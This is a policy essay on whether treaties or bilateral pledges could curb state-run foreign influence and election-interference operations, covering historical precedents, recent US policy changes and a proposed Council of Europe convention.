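The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which France launched in November 2018, is a voluntary statement that governments, companies and charities can support. Its principle on elections concerns “malign interference by foreign actors aimed at undermining electoral processes” through malicious cyber activities. This wording fits an attack on a voter register better than a network of accounts posing as voters. Supporters promise only to strengthen their capacity to prevent such interference, not to refrain from it themselves. The United States joined in 2021, but Russia and China have not.

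Xi Jinping reportedly gave Joe Biden a more direct but unwritten assurance in November 2023 that China would not interfere in the 2024 American election. The following April, Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said that the United States had seen evidence of Chinese attempts to influence the election and “arguably interfere” in it. The word “arguably” illustrates the problem with leaving interference undefined, since Chinese officials could have believed that fake accounts criticising American society did not count as interference.

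The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement on interference. That November, Biden and Xi did agree, in a single sentence, that people and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid the danger of AI making that decision.

A much broader exchange of promises failed in the 1930s. When the United States recognised the Soviet Union in 1933, each government promised to restrain organisations under its direct or indirect control from acts that could harm the other's internal order, including some kinds of propaganda. In 1935 the United States protested after American communists took part in a congress of the Communist International in Moscow. The Soviet government replied that it had accepted no obligations concerning the International, which it treated as an independent body, and a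 modern government could make the same argument about a public relations firm.

In September 2020 Vladimir Putin offered the United States a mutual guarantee of non-interference, including in elections, and American officials dismissed it. Under such a broad guarantee, Russia could have treated American grants to Russian election monitors as a breach.

Narrow promises have a somewhat better record. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not steal companies' secrets online to give their own firms a commercial advantage. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

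A similar pledge on influence could cover election machinery and impersonation:

*Neither State shall disrupt or alter the systems that the other uses to register voters or count votes, or address the other's public while posing as one of its officials or public bodies.*

Both sides might accept this pledge, since neither would want to defend a fake announcement from an election commission. It would cover a mayor's cloned voice and a forged letter from a ministry, but not the invented journalists or fake voters who appear in most operations on record.

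A pledge between Washington and Moscow would protect only those two countries. It would have done nothing for voters in Moldova or schools in Peru, and American allies might fear that Russian operators would turn to them instead. If one side broke the pledge, the other could complain privately and, if that failed, withdraw. The two governments already have channels for such complaints. In October 2016 the Obama administration used one, set up to reduce nuclear risks, to warn Russia about interference in the U.S. election.

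### The American position

The United States was a leading critic of foreign information campaigns until 2025, but it has since dismantled much of its work to counter them. In December 2024 Congress let the authority lapse for the State Department's Global Engagement Center, whose job was to counter foreign propaganda. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor, an office for countering FIMI, in April 2025, saying it had spent millions of dollars silencing and censoring Americans.

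Rubio's supporters could point out that the centre had given a grant to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that rates news sites, including American ones, for advertisers. Defenders of the office replied that it mainly exposed Russian and Chinese campaigns abroad, and that closing it weakened opposition to them. Both descriptions have some basis, but a government could have stopped the grants without closing the office.

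Other measures followed the same policy. The Justice Department had already disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence in February 2025. That September, the State Department ended agreements with European governments on countering foreign disinformation. In December, it barred five Europeans from the country over what it called censorship, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. In January 2026, the White House ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the Freedom Online Coalition and a European centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats. In November 2026, EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) listed "US attacks on counter-disinformation" among its main topics.

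This does not prove that Washington would reject every rule on foreign deception. The administration mainly objects to officials judging what citizens say, which a clause that binds only states would not require. It also joined the UN consensus on covert information campaigns in July 2025. But the same clause would restrict clandestine operations that the American military still wants to run, and the administration has shown little sign that it would give them up for a treaty. The United States is only an observer at the Council of Europe. The Council's *Volume of Decisions* (2026) lists the deputy permanent observer as the US representative at the Chişinău session.

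### A treaty among the like-minded

European governments could adopt a treaty without the United States, Russia and China, but they would face the objection that it binds only the states that would comply anyway. Russia would have no obligation to the parties under the new rule, even if its contractors cloned newspaper websites.

The objection assumes too much about the members, because the revised clause could restrain a state that is likely to join. If France directed the fake accounts that Facebook linked to people associated with the French military, it did something the clause would prohibit. But those accounts targeted African countries that might never join a European convention, so the clause should protect the public of every state, not just of other parties.

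Supporters can also argue that a shared definition would help governments act together against states that haven't joined the treaty. In October 2024 the EU created a sanctions regime for Russia's destabilising activities abroad, which include information manipulation. Norway, Switzerland and Britain decide separately whether to follow EU sanctions. If they and the EU had all accepted the same definition and standard of evidence, they could more easily freeze a firm's assets on the same day, before it moved its money. Russia would not have broken a treaty it never joined, so the sanctions would need another legal basis.

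A treaty that begins with a few states can also grow. The Council of Europe opened its Budapest Convention on cybercrime for signature in 2001, and about 80 countries have now joined, including the United States and Japan. The convention set a widely used standard without settling the dispute with Russia, which never joined and later promoted the rival UN convention.

The treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a less encouraging precedent. Most countries joined after 1997, and for many years even the United States, which stayed out, largely avoided using such mines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they were leaving because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never accepted the ban. Intelligence services in the same countries could argue that they need covert influence in Russia as long as Russia uses it against them. A ban on false identities would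 be easier to accept than a ban on mines, since parties could still broadcast openly to Russians, but the pressure to leave would be similar.

The Council of Europe can set up an agreement without the support of all its members. At its recent session in Chişinău, 34 of the 46 backed an arrangement to manage a special tribunal on Russia's aggression against Ukraine. The EU, Australia and Costa Rica also took part. Hungary, Serbia and Türkiye were among the members that did not back it. Ministers at the same session adopted a protocol on recovering criminal assets that needs only five ratifications to take effect. A convention on influence operations could also start with only some of the members, and including states from outside Europe would make it harder to dismiss as a European project.

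A convention among like-minded states is worth negotiating if its members promise to stop using false identities. Without that promise, it could still improve cooperation, but Russia and China could fairly say that Europeans had written a rule only for others. The convention should also let both countries join later on the same terms, though neither is likely to soon.
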